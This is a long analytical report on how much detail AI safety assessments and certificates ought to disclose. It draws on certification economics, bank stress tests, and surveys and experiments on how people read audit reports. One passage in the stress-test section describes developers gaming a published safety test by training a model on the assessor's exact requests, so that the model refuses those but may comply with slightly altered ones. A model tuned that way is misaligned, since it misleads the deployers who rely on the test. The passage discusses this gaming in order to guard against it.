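Grossman suggests that a seller who cannot describe quality in a checkable way can offer a warranty instead. A buyer who will be fully compensated for a breakdown does not need to know how likely one is. A developer could similarly promise to compensate the bank for a leak of account details. This works only for failures that both sides can recognise afterwards and that the developer can afford to pay for, so it does not cover the catastrophic harms that safety frameworks address. A payment to the bank also would not compensate outsiders harmed by someone else's misuse of the model.

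### What a certifier gains by revealing little

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999), a certifier rather than the seller decides what to reveal. The certifier can discover quality and wants to maximise its own income. If it has no competitors, it does best to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

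Suppose, for example, that developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that each developer knows its own quality, and that deployers pay what they expect a product to be worth. Without a certifier, every developer sells at the average, 0.5. If a certifier offers a certificate to all but the very worst, deployers assume that any developer without one is among the very worst and that its product is worth about 0. The certifier can therefore charge almost 0.5, and nearly every developer will pay. Deployers learn almost nothing, because they still expect a certified product to be worth about 0.5.

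Publishing exact scores would earn the certifier at most a quarter of what the nearly empty certificate brings in. If the certifier charged a fee *f*, a developer of quality *x* would compare *x* − *f*, its score minus the fee, with *x*/2, the average quality of the developers below it that stay out. Only developers above 2*f* would apply. The certifier's income, averaged over all developers, would be *f*(1 − 2*f*), which peaks at 0.125 when the fee is 0.25.

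When certifiers compete, a strong developer can go to a rival certifier that will publish its score. Lizzeri shows that such competition can lead to full disclosure. Its effect on welfare is less clear. Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, in *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, attribute the coarseness of credit ratings to rating agencies' pursuit of revenue, but find that coarse ratings may be better for society than precise ones. They also find that more competition among agencies can help or harm, depending on the circumstances.

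In Lizzeri's model, the certifier has power over sellers because they fear going uncertified. AI assessors seem to be in a weaker position than developers, who are few and large and negotiate the terms of each assessment. If an AI attestation reveals little, the developer's bargaining power is therefore a more likely cause than the assessor's. Lizzeri's argument also does not apply to an assessor funded by a charity or a government, because it has no fee to maximise.

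Certification can also change quality, which the calculation above treats as fixed. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier gives the seller more reason to produce good products, though quality stays lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed. The certifier can achieve its aims with anything from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure. If buyers see only a pass-or-fail certificate, a developer gains nothing in the market from exceeding the standard, so the level of the standard matters a great deal.

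### Whether failed assessments should be public

A developer can conceal a poor result by hiding that an assessment took place. Credit rating agencies have long let clients do this. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) describes how a firm that disliked a proposed rating, and had lost its appeal, could pay the agency a "break-up fee" instead of having the rating published. Academic journals also do not list the papers they reject.

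Farhi and colleagues analyse a seller who does not yet know whether the quality of its product is high, low or abysmal. A strict certifier passes only high-quality products, while a lenient one also passes low-quality ones. Buyers refuse uncertified products. The seller can go straight to the lenient certifier, or try the strict one first and, if rejected, turn to the lenient one after a delay.

This example uses invented figures and leaves aside abysmal products. A developer's product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Deployers pay 1 for high quality, 0.6 for low quality and 0.8 if they cannot tell which it is. The delay after a rejection reduces the value of a sale by 10%.

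If everyone else goes to the lenient assessor, its certificate is worth 0.8. A single developer can do better by trying the strict assessor first. It has a 50% chance of earning 1 and a 50% chance of failing privately and selling later with a lenient certificate for 0.8, worth 0.72 after the delay. The average is 0.86. But every developer has the same incentive, and once they all try the strict assessor first, deployers soon realise that anyone with a lenient certificate has failed the strict one. The lenient certificate's value drops to 0.6, or 0.54 after the delay, and the average falls to 0.77, less than the 0.8 each developer would have earned if all had gone straight to the lenient assessor.

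If a law made failures public, a developer could no longer pass off a failed product as an untested one. Developers would then go straight to the lenient assessor, which would yield 0.8, instead of trying the strict one first, which would still yield 0.77 on average. Each developer would gain 0.03, but deployers could no longer tell high quality from low. Farhi and colleagues find more generally that mandatory transparency about rejections never hurts sellers as a group but may help or hurt buyers. It can also reduce quality, because sellers who do not seek the strict certificate have less reason to invest in the quality it requires.

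This result is awkward for anyone who wants failed AI assessments published to protect deployers. But it depends heavily on buyers working out for themselves that a lenient certificate may conceal a failure, and Farhi and colleagues accept that the case for transparency is stronger when buyers are naive. The result also depends on there being a choice between strict and lenient certifiers whose standards buyers understand. AI has no settled ranking of assessors, and a deployer who doesn't know which are strict cannot make that inference. News of a failure may also leak when there are few developers and assessors. Farhi and colleagues allow for such leaks, which make a strict assessor a riskier choice.

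Farhi and colleagues conclude that certifiers hide rejections because sellers choose which certifier to use, and the result holds even when buyers pay. State licensing exams, where the candidate cannot choose the examiner, are more open. Paying for AI assessments from a public fund would therefore not remove the incentive for secrecy if each developer could still choose its assessor.

Sellers prefer precise grades, however, when they can charge a premium to buyers with special needs, such as the many pension funds that are allowed to hold only highly rated securities. A developer that hopes to sell to banks or hospitals with unusually strict requirements could have the same reason to volunteer detail that other customers would ignore.

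### How coarse grades can tell the public more

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) models a certifier that measures quality exactly, charges no fee and wants only to inform the public. The paper proves that even this certifier should not publish every exact score if sellers can refuse to take part, because more sellers apply when grades are coarse.

In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's main example, quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each developer knows its own quality, and certification takes time and trouble equivalent to *c* on the quality scale. Deployers value each developer at its expected quality, given its grade or lack of one. The remaining uncertainty is the average squared gap between a developer's true quality and the deployers' estimate. If deployers know only that a developer's quality lies in a range of width *w*, that uncertainty is the variance of an even spread,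 *w*²/12. With no certification, the width is 1 and the uncertainty is about 0.083.

With exact grades, a developer at the cutoff *x* gains equally from applying and staying out, so *x* − *c* = *x*/2, and *x* = 2*c*. At a cost of 0.4, only developers above 0.8 apply. Deployers then know the exact quality of the 20% who apply, but only that the rest lie between 0 and 0.8. The variance among the rest is 0.8²/12, or 0.0533, and multiplying by their 80% share gives an overall uncertainty of 0.043. At a cost of 0.2, the cutoff falls to 0.4. The variance among the rest is then 0.4²/12, or 0.0133, and multiplying by their 40% share gives an overall uncertainty of 0.005.

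With a pass/fail certificate at a threshold of 0.5, developers that pass have an average quality of 0.75, and those without a certificate average 0.25. Passing is therefore worth 0.5, and every developer in the top half applies whenever the cost is 0.5 or less. Quality spans a range of 0.5 within each group, so the uncertainty is 0.5²/12 = 0.021 at either cost.

Pass/fail therefore leaves half as much uncertainty as exact grades when certification costs 0.4, and about four times as much when it costs 0.2. They leave equal uncertainty at a cost of about 0.31. Pass/fail does better at the higher cost because more developers choose to be certified. For example, a developer of quality 0.6 would not pay 0.4 for an exact grade, but would pay it for a passing grade shared by developers whose quality averages 0.75.

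A third scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call "honors" grading, beats both in this example. The certifier publishes exact scores for the best developers and a simple pass for those in the middle. The pass mark is *c* and the honours mark is 2*c*. At a cost of 0.4, developers between 0.4 and 0.8 receive a pass and an estimated quality of 0.6, or 0.2 after the cost. Those below 0.4 stay out, and their average quality is also 0.2, so a pass is just worth its cost. Uncertainty remains only within two groups of width *c*, and totals 2 × *c* × *c*²/12, or *c*³/6.

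| Scheme | Share certified, *c* = 0.4 | Uncertainty, *c* = 0.4 | Share certified, *c* = 0.2 | Uncertainty, *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grades | 20% | 0.043 | 60% | 0.005 |
| Pass/fail at 0.5 | 50% | 0.021 | 50% | 0.021 |
| Honours | 60% | 0.011 | 80% | 0.001 |

For other distributions of quality, Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the most informative scheme is always either pass/fail or honours. As the cost of certification approaches zero, the best honours scheme grades nearly everyone exactly, so the argument for coarse grades depends on how much certification costs the developer. If most sellers are good and the cost is high, a certifier who insists on exact grades may get no applicants.

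The assessor's fee is unlikely to decide whether a leading AI developer seeks certification. Staff time, exposed trade secrets and help for attackers may well matter more, and the last two grow with the amount of detail published. Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that coarse and exact grading cost the same, which understates how much exact grading deters AI developers from seeking certification. Suppose that an assessment costs the developer 0.2 and publishing every result adds another 0.15. Exact grading then has a cutoff of 0.7 and leaves an uncertainty of 0.029, compared with 0.021 for pass/fail. At equal cost, exact grading would have left much less uncertainty than pass/fail.

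Confidentiality agreements reduce these extra costs but do not remove the deterrent. A mediocre developer stays out because exact grades would lower what deployers will pay, and deployers learn just as much from a confidential report as from a public one. Under a coarse scheme, Grossman's argument applies to everyone who passes if developers can show customers their full results, as they can with a SOC 2 report. The best developers show their results, deployers grow suspicious of the others, and the shared grade loses the value that attracted mediocre developers. A coarse scheme therefore works as Harbaugh and Rasmusen intend only if exact results stay confidential from buyers too, as they typically do when Underwriters Laboratory certifies product safety.

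The comparison also treats quality as one number, but a control-by-control report contains 40 separate findings. Even an exact overall score of 0.83 would not answer the bank's question about Vietnamese. For a deployer with unusual needs, a pass/fail result therefore loses far more information than the variance in the table suggests. Harbaugh and Rasmusen do find a case for several grades, such as the silver, gold and platinum levels for green buildings, when buyers already hold different opinions of different sellers. A low grade may be well worth seeking for an unknown developer but not for one with a strong reputation.

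### Stress tests, risk-sharing and gaming

Bank regulators also have to choose how much detail to disclose, and they have more information than any AI assessor does. Since the 2008 crisis, they have run stress tests, which estimate whether each bank could survive a severe shock. Congress required the Federal Reserve to disclose the results but, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, left the level of detail to regulators.

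*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013, revised 2018) shows how too much detail can cause losses that banks would otherwise avoid. In the paper's model, a bank suffers a sudden loss if its capital falls below a critical level, perhaps because depositors run. It can protect itself by selling its risky assets at their expected value. Suppose the critical level is 1, and the regulator expects one bank's assets to be worth 0.9 and another's 1.2. If nobody else knows which is which, both banks can sell at the average of 1.05 and stay safe. If the regulator publishes the figures, the weaker bank can get only 0.9. Economists call this loss of insurance through early information the Hirshleifer effect.

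In bad times, some disclosure is necessary. If three banks have expected values of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, their average is 0.9, so without any information all three would sell for less than the critical level of 1. The regulator can save two of them by giving the same high score to the banks at 0.9 and 1.1, whose average is 1, and a low score to the third. Publishing exact figures would save only the strongest. If banks already know their own condition, the strongest may refuse to sell for 1, so the regulator generally has to reveal more to persuade strong banks to take part.

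Little of this carries over to AI. A weak bank that shares a grade with a strong one can become safe because the grade brings in money, but a good certificate does not strengthen a weak misuse filter, and deployers who cannot identify the weak filter will not add safeguards of their own. Liability insurance offers a parallel, because if assessors published each developer's weaknesses before it bought cover, the weakest developers might find none they could afford. The timing of disclosure offers a closer one, because publishing a flaw before the developer can repair it may prompt an attack, much as a bad stress test can cause a bank run. This supports delaying disclosure more than it supports permanent secrecy.

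A second concern from banking applies more directly. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) weighs the market discipline that disclosure brings against several costs, including the risk that banks will change their behaviour to look good on the test. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* adds, in its review of such work, that regulators who publish what they learn may collect less information from banks. *The dark side of stress tests* (2018) offers some evidence that the 2011 and 2014 tests lowered risk-adjusted expected profits at some banks.

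AI developers could game a published test unusually directly by training the model on the assessor's exact requests. The model would then refuse those requests but might comply with slightly different ones. An assessor can reduce this risk by publishing the type of test, the effort and the result, while keeping the individual requests secret until it stops using them. But a developer that cannot guess what will pass a secret test may hold back a useful, safe product. The case for secrecy also applies only to the test's contents, so it does not justify hiding the fact that the developer never tested two languages.

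### When assessment is compulsory

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's case for coarse grades disappears if developers cannot refuse certification. In their example, compulsory certification with exact grades would leave no uncertainty, while pass/fail grades would leave uncertainty of 0.021. Product labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries, and only five had exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels they found had fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. Five mandatory labels are a small sample, and appliances, unlike AI systems, do not have adversaries who study the label.

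A legal duty to undergo an audit, such as the one in Illinois, also removes some of the doubt that blocks unravelling, because deployers know that a report exists. If the law lets the developer decide whether to publish the report, withholding it looks more suspicious, though the developer can still cite security as the reason. Lizzeri's argument is also weaker here, since the certifier no longer needs to attract customers with a nearly guaranteed pass. But the problem that Farhi and colleagues describe remains if developers may choose among approved assessors. Developers can still look for a lenient assessor, or drop one whose draft they dislike, unless the law assigns assessors or makes each appointment public.

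The arguments about risk-sharing, gaming and attackers do not depend on participation being voluntary, so they apply equally to a compulsory scheme. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, the regulator already has the information and still has reason to withhold some of it.

A law that requires a developer to hire an assessor may also leave the developer some control over what the assessor learns. Staff still decide how candidly to answer questions, and the developer may still negotiate which products and controls the assessor examines. If every exception becomes public, managers have a reason to press for an assessment that covers fewer controls and uses vaguer criteria. The developer then complies with the law but keeps out of the assessment whatever it would once have kept private by refusing to be assessed.

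## Surveys of what readers think an assurance report promises

For about fifty years, researchers have asked investors, bankers and members of the public what a financial audit guarantees, and many respondents have described more than auditors promise. Accountants call this difference the expectation gap. The evidence on AI assurance is newer and more limited, but it already shows some of the same misunderstandings. The economic models leave these out because they assume that buyers know what a certificate means, even if they don't know how good the product is.

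### The parts of the gap

Carl Liggio, the general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young, introduced the term "expectation gap" in 1974. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), by the global accountants' body ACCA, quotes his definition of it as the difference between the level of performance that accountants envisage and the level that users of financial statements envisage. This definition does not assume that either side is right. According to Lee and Ali's *The ‘Knowledge Gap’ and ‘Deficient Performance Gap’ between Auditors and Corporate Managers*, the Cohen Commission, an American inquiry into auditors' responsibilities, asked in 1978 whether the public expects or needs more than auditors can reasonably accomplish. That question made it possible to distinguish fair expectations from unfair ones.

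In 1993, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter extended the idea by comparing what society expects of auditors with how well it thinks they perform, and dividing the difference into three parts. The definitions below follow *Impact of Audit Education on Perceptions of Deficient Auditor Performance*, and the AI examples are invented.

- **Unreasonable expectations:** Society expects something that auditors cannot reasonably do. A deployer might expect an AI assessor to guarantee that nobody will ever get past a misuse filter.
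- **Deficient standards:** Auditors could reasonably do what society expects, but no law or standard requires it. A deployer might expect the assessor to attack the filter, when the criteria ask only for a check that the developer keeps test records.
- **Deficient performance:** The law or a standard already requires the work, but society thinks auditors do it badly. The criteria might require the assessor to inspect the test records, and the deployer might suspect that the assessor only read the policy.

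In 1989, Porter surveyed New Zealanders by mail about 30 possible duties of an auditor. Her respondents included auditors, company officers, financial analysts, academics, lawyers, journalists and members of the general public. According to Quick's (2020) review of several decades of surveys, *The audit expectation gap*, she attributed 50% of the gap to deficient standards, 34% to unreasonable expectations and 16% to deficient performance. Two-thirds of the gap therefore concerned duties that people could reasonably expect auditors to perform. This weakens the case for blaming the gap on public ignorance, an explanation that ACCA concedes some accountants may have used to resist change.

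The percentages depend on the list of duties. If Porter had added ten far-fetched duties to her 30, the share of unreasonable expectations would probably have risen. A 2017 survey in Libya produced almost the same division as Porter's, with 49% for standards, 36% for unreasonable expectations and 15% for performance. But results also vary by country. In a 2004 comparison, Porter and Gowthorpe found that unreasonable expectations contributed most in Britain and deficient standards most in New Zealand.

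Porter, Ó hÓgartaigh and Baskerville returned to the two countries with a list of 55 duties and questioned auditors, audited companies, and people inside and outside the financial world who benefit from audits. In their 2012 paper, they found that much the same duties made up each part of the gap in both countries, but that the whole gap was 40% wider in New Zealand. In a 2009 paper, they had reported that the gap had narrowed substantially in Britain over time and widened slightly in New Zealand. The gap differs so much between these two English-speaking countries that nobody should apply Porter's percentages to AI. Her division of the gap into three parts is still useful because each part calls for a different remedy.

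### What investors and the public believe about audits

In a 1994 survey of American investors by Epstein and Geiger, which Quick summarises, 47% wanted audits to give absolute assurance that accounts contained no material misstatements due to error, and 71% wanted the same for fraud. Auditors offer only reasonable assurance, which falls short of certainty. These answers do not prove that the investors misunderstood audits, since they could have wanted a guarantee while knowing that audits do not provide one.

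In 2012, Bedard and colleagues tested beliefs more directly by asking professional and non-professional American investors which information auditors had checked. The professionals did better, but many people in both groups wrongly thought that auditors had checked information outside the financial statements. If a developer's website displays an attestation beside a dozen safety claims, a deployer could similarly assume that the assessor examined all of them, when it may have examined only one.

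Even people who work with auditors misjudge what they do. In a Dutch survey from 2017, company staff who prepare accounts expected auditors to treat some errors as material that auditors themselves consider too small to matter. An AI assessor who calls three exceptions immaterial may likewise be applying a more forgiving threshold than customers imagine. Ruhnke and Schmidt, who surveyed Germans in 2014, found that the public expected too much of auditors, but also that auditors were not fully aware of their own responsibilities.

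Readers do not always expect too much from an assurance report. Schelluch and Gay surveyed Australians in 2006 about auditors' reports on financial forecasts, and found that auditors considered the forecasts more reliable than shareholders or the companies' own accountants did. Forecasts may be a closer parallel to AI safety than past accounts are, because a deployer mainly wants to know how a model will behave after the assessment.

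ACCA ran the largest of these public surveys, with 1,000 people in each of 11 countries, including Britain, Australia, Malaysia, Greece and South Africa.

| What ACCA asked | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four descriptions fits an auditor's role? | The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are true and fair and free of material mistakes (the correct answer) | 34% |
| Would companies stop failing if auditors did their job properly? | Yes | 55% |
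| What do you expect of auditors on fraud? | They should always detect and report any fraud | 35% |
| Should audit evolve to prevent company failures? | Yes | 70% |

In the first result, British respondents did no better than random guessing, with 25% choosing the correct answer from four options. Greece did best, with 48%. But the wrong answers were close to the right one. In one of them, the auditor "verifies" that the accounts have no material mistakes instead of giving an opinion on whether they do. That difference matters a great deal to an accountant, but a respondent who missed it could still have a fair idea of what an audit is for.

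The second question is ambiguous. ACCA interprets a "yes" as a belief that following existing auditing standards would prevent company failures, but a respondent could also have meant that auditors should have a different job. The question mixes what people think auditors do with what they want auditors to do, and ACCA's own analysis depends on keeping these separate. ACCA divides the expectation gap into a knowledge gap (people are wrong about what auditors do), a performance gap (auditors don't do what the rules require) and an evolution gap (people want auditors to do more than the rules require).

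ACCA also asked respondents to choose from a list what an audit report contains. Fewer than half chose each item, including the auditor's opinion. ACCA suggests that the public rarely reads these reports, and cites the British competition authority's view that most people never will.

Respondents were less enthusiastic about the higher fees and longer time a wider audit would involve. About a third would accept a small increase in fees, and 31% would accept a small increase in the time an audit takes. In four of the 11 countries, the most popular answer was that audits should take less time. Surveys that ask the public whether AI developers should disclose more are likely to face the same difficulty, because people can easily support disclosure when the question does not mention its possible drawbacks, such as helping attackers.

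People who understood audits better made more modest demands. Among respondents who described the auditor's role correctly, 46% accepted that auditors should look for fraud that materially affects the accounts but cannot always find it. Only 18% of those who thought that an auditor verifies the accuracy of the accounts agreed. ACCA concludes that better public knowledge would make debates about reform more productive. However, both "correct" answers were long and carefully qualified, and some people may simply prefer such answers, which weakens the evidence that knowledge moderates demands. More than half of the best-informed group still did not choose the modest option.

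### The same gap in AI assurance

In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a University of Tokyo study group that included several Deloitte staff gave an early account of an AI version of the gap (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The group points out that an assessor can examine an AI system itself or its provider's controls. If the system is too complex to examine, or if nobody has agreed on how to do so, the assessor can vouch only for the controls. But the public may want to hear that the system is safe and always works correctly.

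Ema and colleagues give the example of software that decides which job applicants to hire. The public might expect an audit to confirm that the software always makes the right decision or has no bias. An assessor could confirm only that its accuracy stays within limits set in advance and that it meets a definition of fairness chosen by the assessor and the company's management. Ema and colleagues based this on their own discussions and interviews with experts, so it is a prediction about the public rather than a measurement.

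The prediction also combines two expectations that Porter would have separated. Nobody can guarantee that hiring software will always be right, so it is unreasonable to expect that, but it is reasonable to expect an assessor to test the system as well as the company's paperwork. Testers under the AIUC-1 scheme already try to make AI agents misbehave. Where an attestation covers only the company's controls, a disappointed public may have a fair complaint about the criteria.

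Some people also assume that certification is compulsory. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites a British poll in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. The figure probably comes from an online survey of 2,011 people that Public First ran in late 2024, described in *New Polling for the Center for Long Term Resilience (CLTR)* (Murphy, 2025). People who believe this would assume that any AI tool on the market has a certificate, so they would not see a missing one as a warning.

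*Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), by the research firm Thinks Insight & Strategy, examined the public's views in more depth for the British government. Its 35 participants each joined two 90-minute online discussions, a week apart. Most preferred signs they could recognise quickly, such as a familiar brand or a certification mark, to details, and compared AI certificates to the British Lion stamp on eggs. Most were satisfied to know that an independent, expert body had certified a product, and they cared at least as much about who had done the checking as about how it was done.

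Participants trusted face recognition on their phones without knowing whether anyone had assessed it, but many would not trust a self-driving car even if it had been certified. Some wanted to see other people use such cars safely first. The researchers concluded that assurance may be more valuable for high-risk uses, where people want to know more about the checks, but that it will not always be enough.

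The wording of a certificate affected what participants thought it meant. They found "a certified product" clear and fairly reassuring. They least liked "an AI product developed by a certified AI company", because they assumed the developers would be checking their own work. This is a problem for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers a company's management of AI and not its products. A developer that describes its certificate accurately may get little credit for it, and may be tempted to imply that the product was certified, which the certification rules forbid.

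A sample of 35 people is too small to represent a country, and their answers seem to conflict with a larger poll. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 American adults would require AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and that the same share supported independent review before release. Both findings could be true, because people may want test results published so that journalists, researchers or regulators can read them, even if they don't intend to read the results themselves.

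Neither study shows whether anyone would open a 60-page report or change a decision because of it, since surveys and focus groups record only what people believe and say they want. The discussions also influenced what people asked for. Thinks Insight & Strategy noticed that participants requested more detail about assurance only after discussing it at length, although they already used products such as Alexa without any such detail. Quick adds that people who take surveys on the expectation gap can easily guess the surveys' purpose, which may bias their answers, and recommends more experiments.

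### Assessors disagree about what they promise

Liggio compared users' expectations with those of accountants, who shared a profession and a body of standards. AI assessors have less in common. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, evaluations, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should check claims about an AI system's performance and risks, but disagreed about which activities this involves and how to use the word "audit". Some with experience in finance wanted to reserve it for work with a precise regulatory meaning, while others used it as a convenient label when talking to clients.

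Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "assurance" for a constructive review that can take place at any stage of a system's life, and associate "audit" with a search for failures after release. The British focus groups took "audit" to mean thorough, regular checks. Even a well-informed deployer who reads that a model "has been audited" therefore cannot tell what was done. An assessor can prevent this misunderstanding by describing the work.

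Several interviewees also criticised ISO/IEC 42001 for covering whether a process exists but not how good it is. One said a company could meet some of the criteria with very little effort or a great deal. In Porter's terms, this is a deficient standard, so the criteria are at fault when a reader wrongly assumes that every certificate holder was thorough.

The interviews also give some indirect evidence about what AI buyers want. One interviewee said that large companies are unsure of their legal risk and want reassurance about liability before they adopt AI. Another, from a multinational consulting firm, described asking a supplier to obtain a certification, a demanding process that allowed the supplier to work with many of the firm's peers. In both accounts, the buyer wants help settling a purchase, and a certificate may provide this better than a list of test results. However, these are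 assurance practitioners' descriptions of their customers, and practitioners have an interest in the demand for certificates. Groves and colleagues note that several interviewees considered their own organisations best placed to set the standards or run the certification.

Buyers who rely on the name behind a certificate also need to know which names deserve trust. One interviewee said that some certifications for assessors "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell them apart. This makes the focus groups' main shortcut, trusting an expert and independent body, less dependable for AI than for eggs.

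Kim and colleagues have prototyped a common method for assessors. It includes interview questions for everyone involved with a system, a rubric for comparing its development and results with good practice, and a report template adapted from accounting. They applied it to a tool that tags business documents at a large company and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience in assurance, auditing or governance. The early results suggest that the method is usable in different organisations and can identify problems specific to each system. However, the researchers ran both trials themselves, and the six experts judged the method from the assessor's side, so the results don't show whether a manager at the housing agency would draw the right conclusions from the finished report.

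### Which misunderstandings more detail could correct

A detailed report is most useful to a reader who is wrong about what the assessor did. If the bank in the earlier example thinks the assessor tested the misuse filter in every language, the entry on Polish and Vietnamese corrects that mistake. Similarly, a statement of scope can correct the belief that an attestation for one model covers all of a developer's products.

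Litjens, Van Buuren and Vergoossen (2015) surveyed Dutch bankers, auditors and company managers. They reported that bankers had the widest expectation gap and wanted more information, while managers were reluctant to let auditors share anything sensitive. Most of the commonly proposed changes to audit reports seemed likely to have little effect. Only information about how the auditor did the work and whether the company could stay in business might have narrowed the gap for all three groups. The closest equivalents for AI are a description of the assessor's tests and a judgment on whether the safeguards will keep working as the model changes. A control-by-control report describes the tests but usually lacks that judgment, because it covers a past period.

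Detail can also raise or lower readers' opinion of an assessor's performance. Descriptions of tests can expose careless work, but they can also reassure a suspicious deployer, for instance by showing that the assessor independently repeated the developer's tests.

When the criteria are inadequate, as they may be for AI in a SOC 2 report, a detailed report reveals the gap, but someone still has to write better criteria and persuade developers to accept them. Until then, the deployer may, with good reason, be less satisfied with the detailed report than with a certificate. The same applies when people expect AI itself to be safer than it is. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) blame a lack of trust in AI on a large gap between the safety that Australians expect and the safety they have. Closing that gap would require safer systems, since an accurate attestation would only confirm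 it.

A list of tests does not correct a reader who expects a guarantee. Someone who believes that an attestation rules out misuse may take 37 clean results from 40 tested controls as proof. The three exceptions might weaken that belief, but the reader could equally conclude that the model will be perfectly safe once the developer fixes them. To correct the mistake, the report would have to say plainly that a filter can pass every test and still fail against a new trick. Researchers have tried rewording audit reports to correct such misunderstandings, with mixed results.

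Members of the public are the least likely to benefit from added detail, since few read audit reports and the British focus groups showed little interest in information about testing. Deployers have more reason to read attestations, but experience alone may not teach them how to interpret one. In a 2009 study of Iranian bank loan officers, Noghondari and Foong found that officers with more accounting knowledge had a smaller expectation gap, but those with more experience did not. Officers with a larger gap also made worse loan decisions. This is only a correlation in one country, but it is rare evidence that the misunderstanding matters in practice. A bank that has bought AI models for years could still misread an attestation if nobody on its staff knows how assessors work.

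## Experiments on how people read assurance reports

Surveys can show that people misunderstand assurance, but it takes an experiment to test whether a better-written report would correct the misunderstanding. Researchers give two groups of readers different versions of a report and ask both groups the same questions. If the answers differ, the change in the report probably caused the difference. Accounting researchers have run such experiments on audits of company accounts and assurance on sustainability claims, so the lessons for AI are inferences from those fields.

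### Telling limited from reasonable assurance

Readers may not be able to judge an assessor's work even from an accurate description of it. In 1997, the IAASB's predecessor proposed a scale of assurance from absolute to low. It expected readers to infer a report's place on the scale partly from the description of the work. Roebuck, Simnett and Ho (2000), in *Understanding assurance services reports*, tested this on shareholders. Their reports covered either historical or forward-looking information and described either more or less work. Shareholders felt more assured by the historical reports, but the amount of work described made no detectable difference to how assured they felt. They wanted assurance reports of this kind, though many did not find the proposed format useful for making decisions.

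This is a problem for the AI Assurance Levels, since the lowest level's sample conclusion relies on the phrase "three-week" to convey how little the assessor did. Anyone can see that a forecast is less certain than a record, but to see that three weeks is short, a deployer has to know how long a thorough evaluation takes, and few do. Still, the two descriptions of work may have been too alike, so one null result does not prove that every description would fail.

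Two of the same researchers then tried different forms of conclusion on 792 shareholders. Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett (2003), in *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance*, identified four forms that assessors were using for environmental and sustainability reports:

- an opinion on procedures
- a negative conclusion
- a positive conclusion
- a positive conclusion with a paragraph on limitations

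Shareholders generally thought the four reports gave less assurance than a traditional high-assurance report, as the assessors intended. The only significant difference among the four was that readers thought the opinion on procedures gave more assurance than the positive conclusion with a limitations paragraph.

Accountants use negative wording to mark limited assurance, but these shareholders drew no significant distinction between the negative and positive forms. The one pair that did differ suggests that a report emphasizing procedures may leave readers more confident than one emphasizing limits, even if the assessor did the same work for both. A control-by-control report describes many procedures, so it may need an equally prominent account of what the assessor left out.

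A more direct method is to tell readers how the two levels compare. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, gave each participant either a limited or a reasonable assurance report. Some reports contrasted their evidence and assurance with those of the other level. In the safety officer example, a limited assurance report on release approvals might add, "We gathered much less evidence than reasonable assurance requires, so our assurance is substantially lower." A reasonable assurance report would add the converse. Low and Boo also measured how much each participant already knew about assurance.

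| Which reports included the contrast | Could less informed readers tell the levels apart? | Could better informed readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| Limited assurance reports only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes, and more strongly |

The middle row describes the rule in force when Low and Boo ran the experiment, and ISAE 3000 still requires the contrast only in limited assurance reports. Someone who reads a reasonable assurance report without the contrast may never learn that a weaker kind exists. An AI assessor could add that sentence with almost no effort and without giving an attacker any information.

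Readers can also misjudge which level of assurance is stronger. In *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues (2017) showed nonprofessional investors a company's financial and sustainability results. They varied the level of assurance on the sustainability results and whether it was reported separately or together with the financial assurance. The level had no effect on investment judgments in combined reports, but in separate reports investors judged the company more favourably when the assurance was limited. Further analysis found that they believed limited assurance was the stronger kind. The wording used for limited assurance, "nothing has come to our attention", may be partly responsible, because it can sound like the result of a long search that found nothing.

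The most informative recent experiment found that readers ranked the two levels of assurance correctly but saw too little difference between them. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) recruited 117 MBA students to stand in for nonprofessional investors, and 110 auditors with an average of 8.7 years' experience. Each participant read about a fictional electronics manufacturer under pressure to use less fresh water, its claim to have beaten its target, and an assurance report at one of the two levels. They then rated how confident they were that the claim was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The table gives the average of the three ratings on a scale from 1 to 11.

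| Readers | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |

Both groups were less confident in limited assurance than in reasonable assurance, but the difference was about half as large among the students as among the auditors. The two groups hardly differed at the reasonable level, while at the limited level the students were 0.69 points more confident. This gap was modest given how much individual answers varied, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 in both groups. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student would have been more confident in limited assurance than a randomly chosen auditor about 60% of the time.

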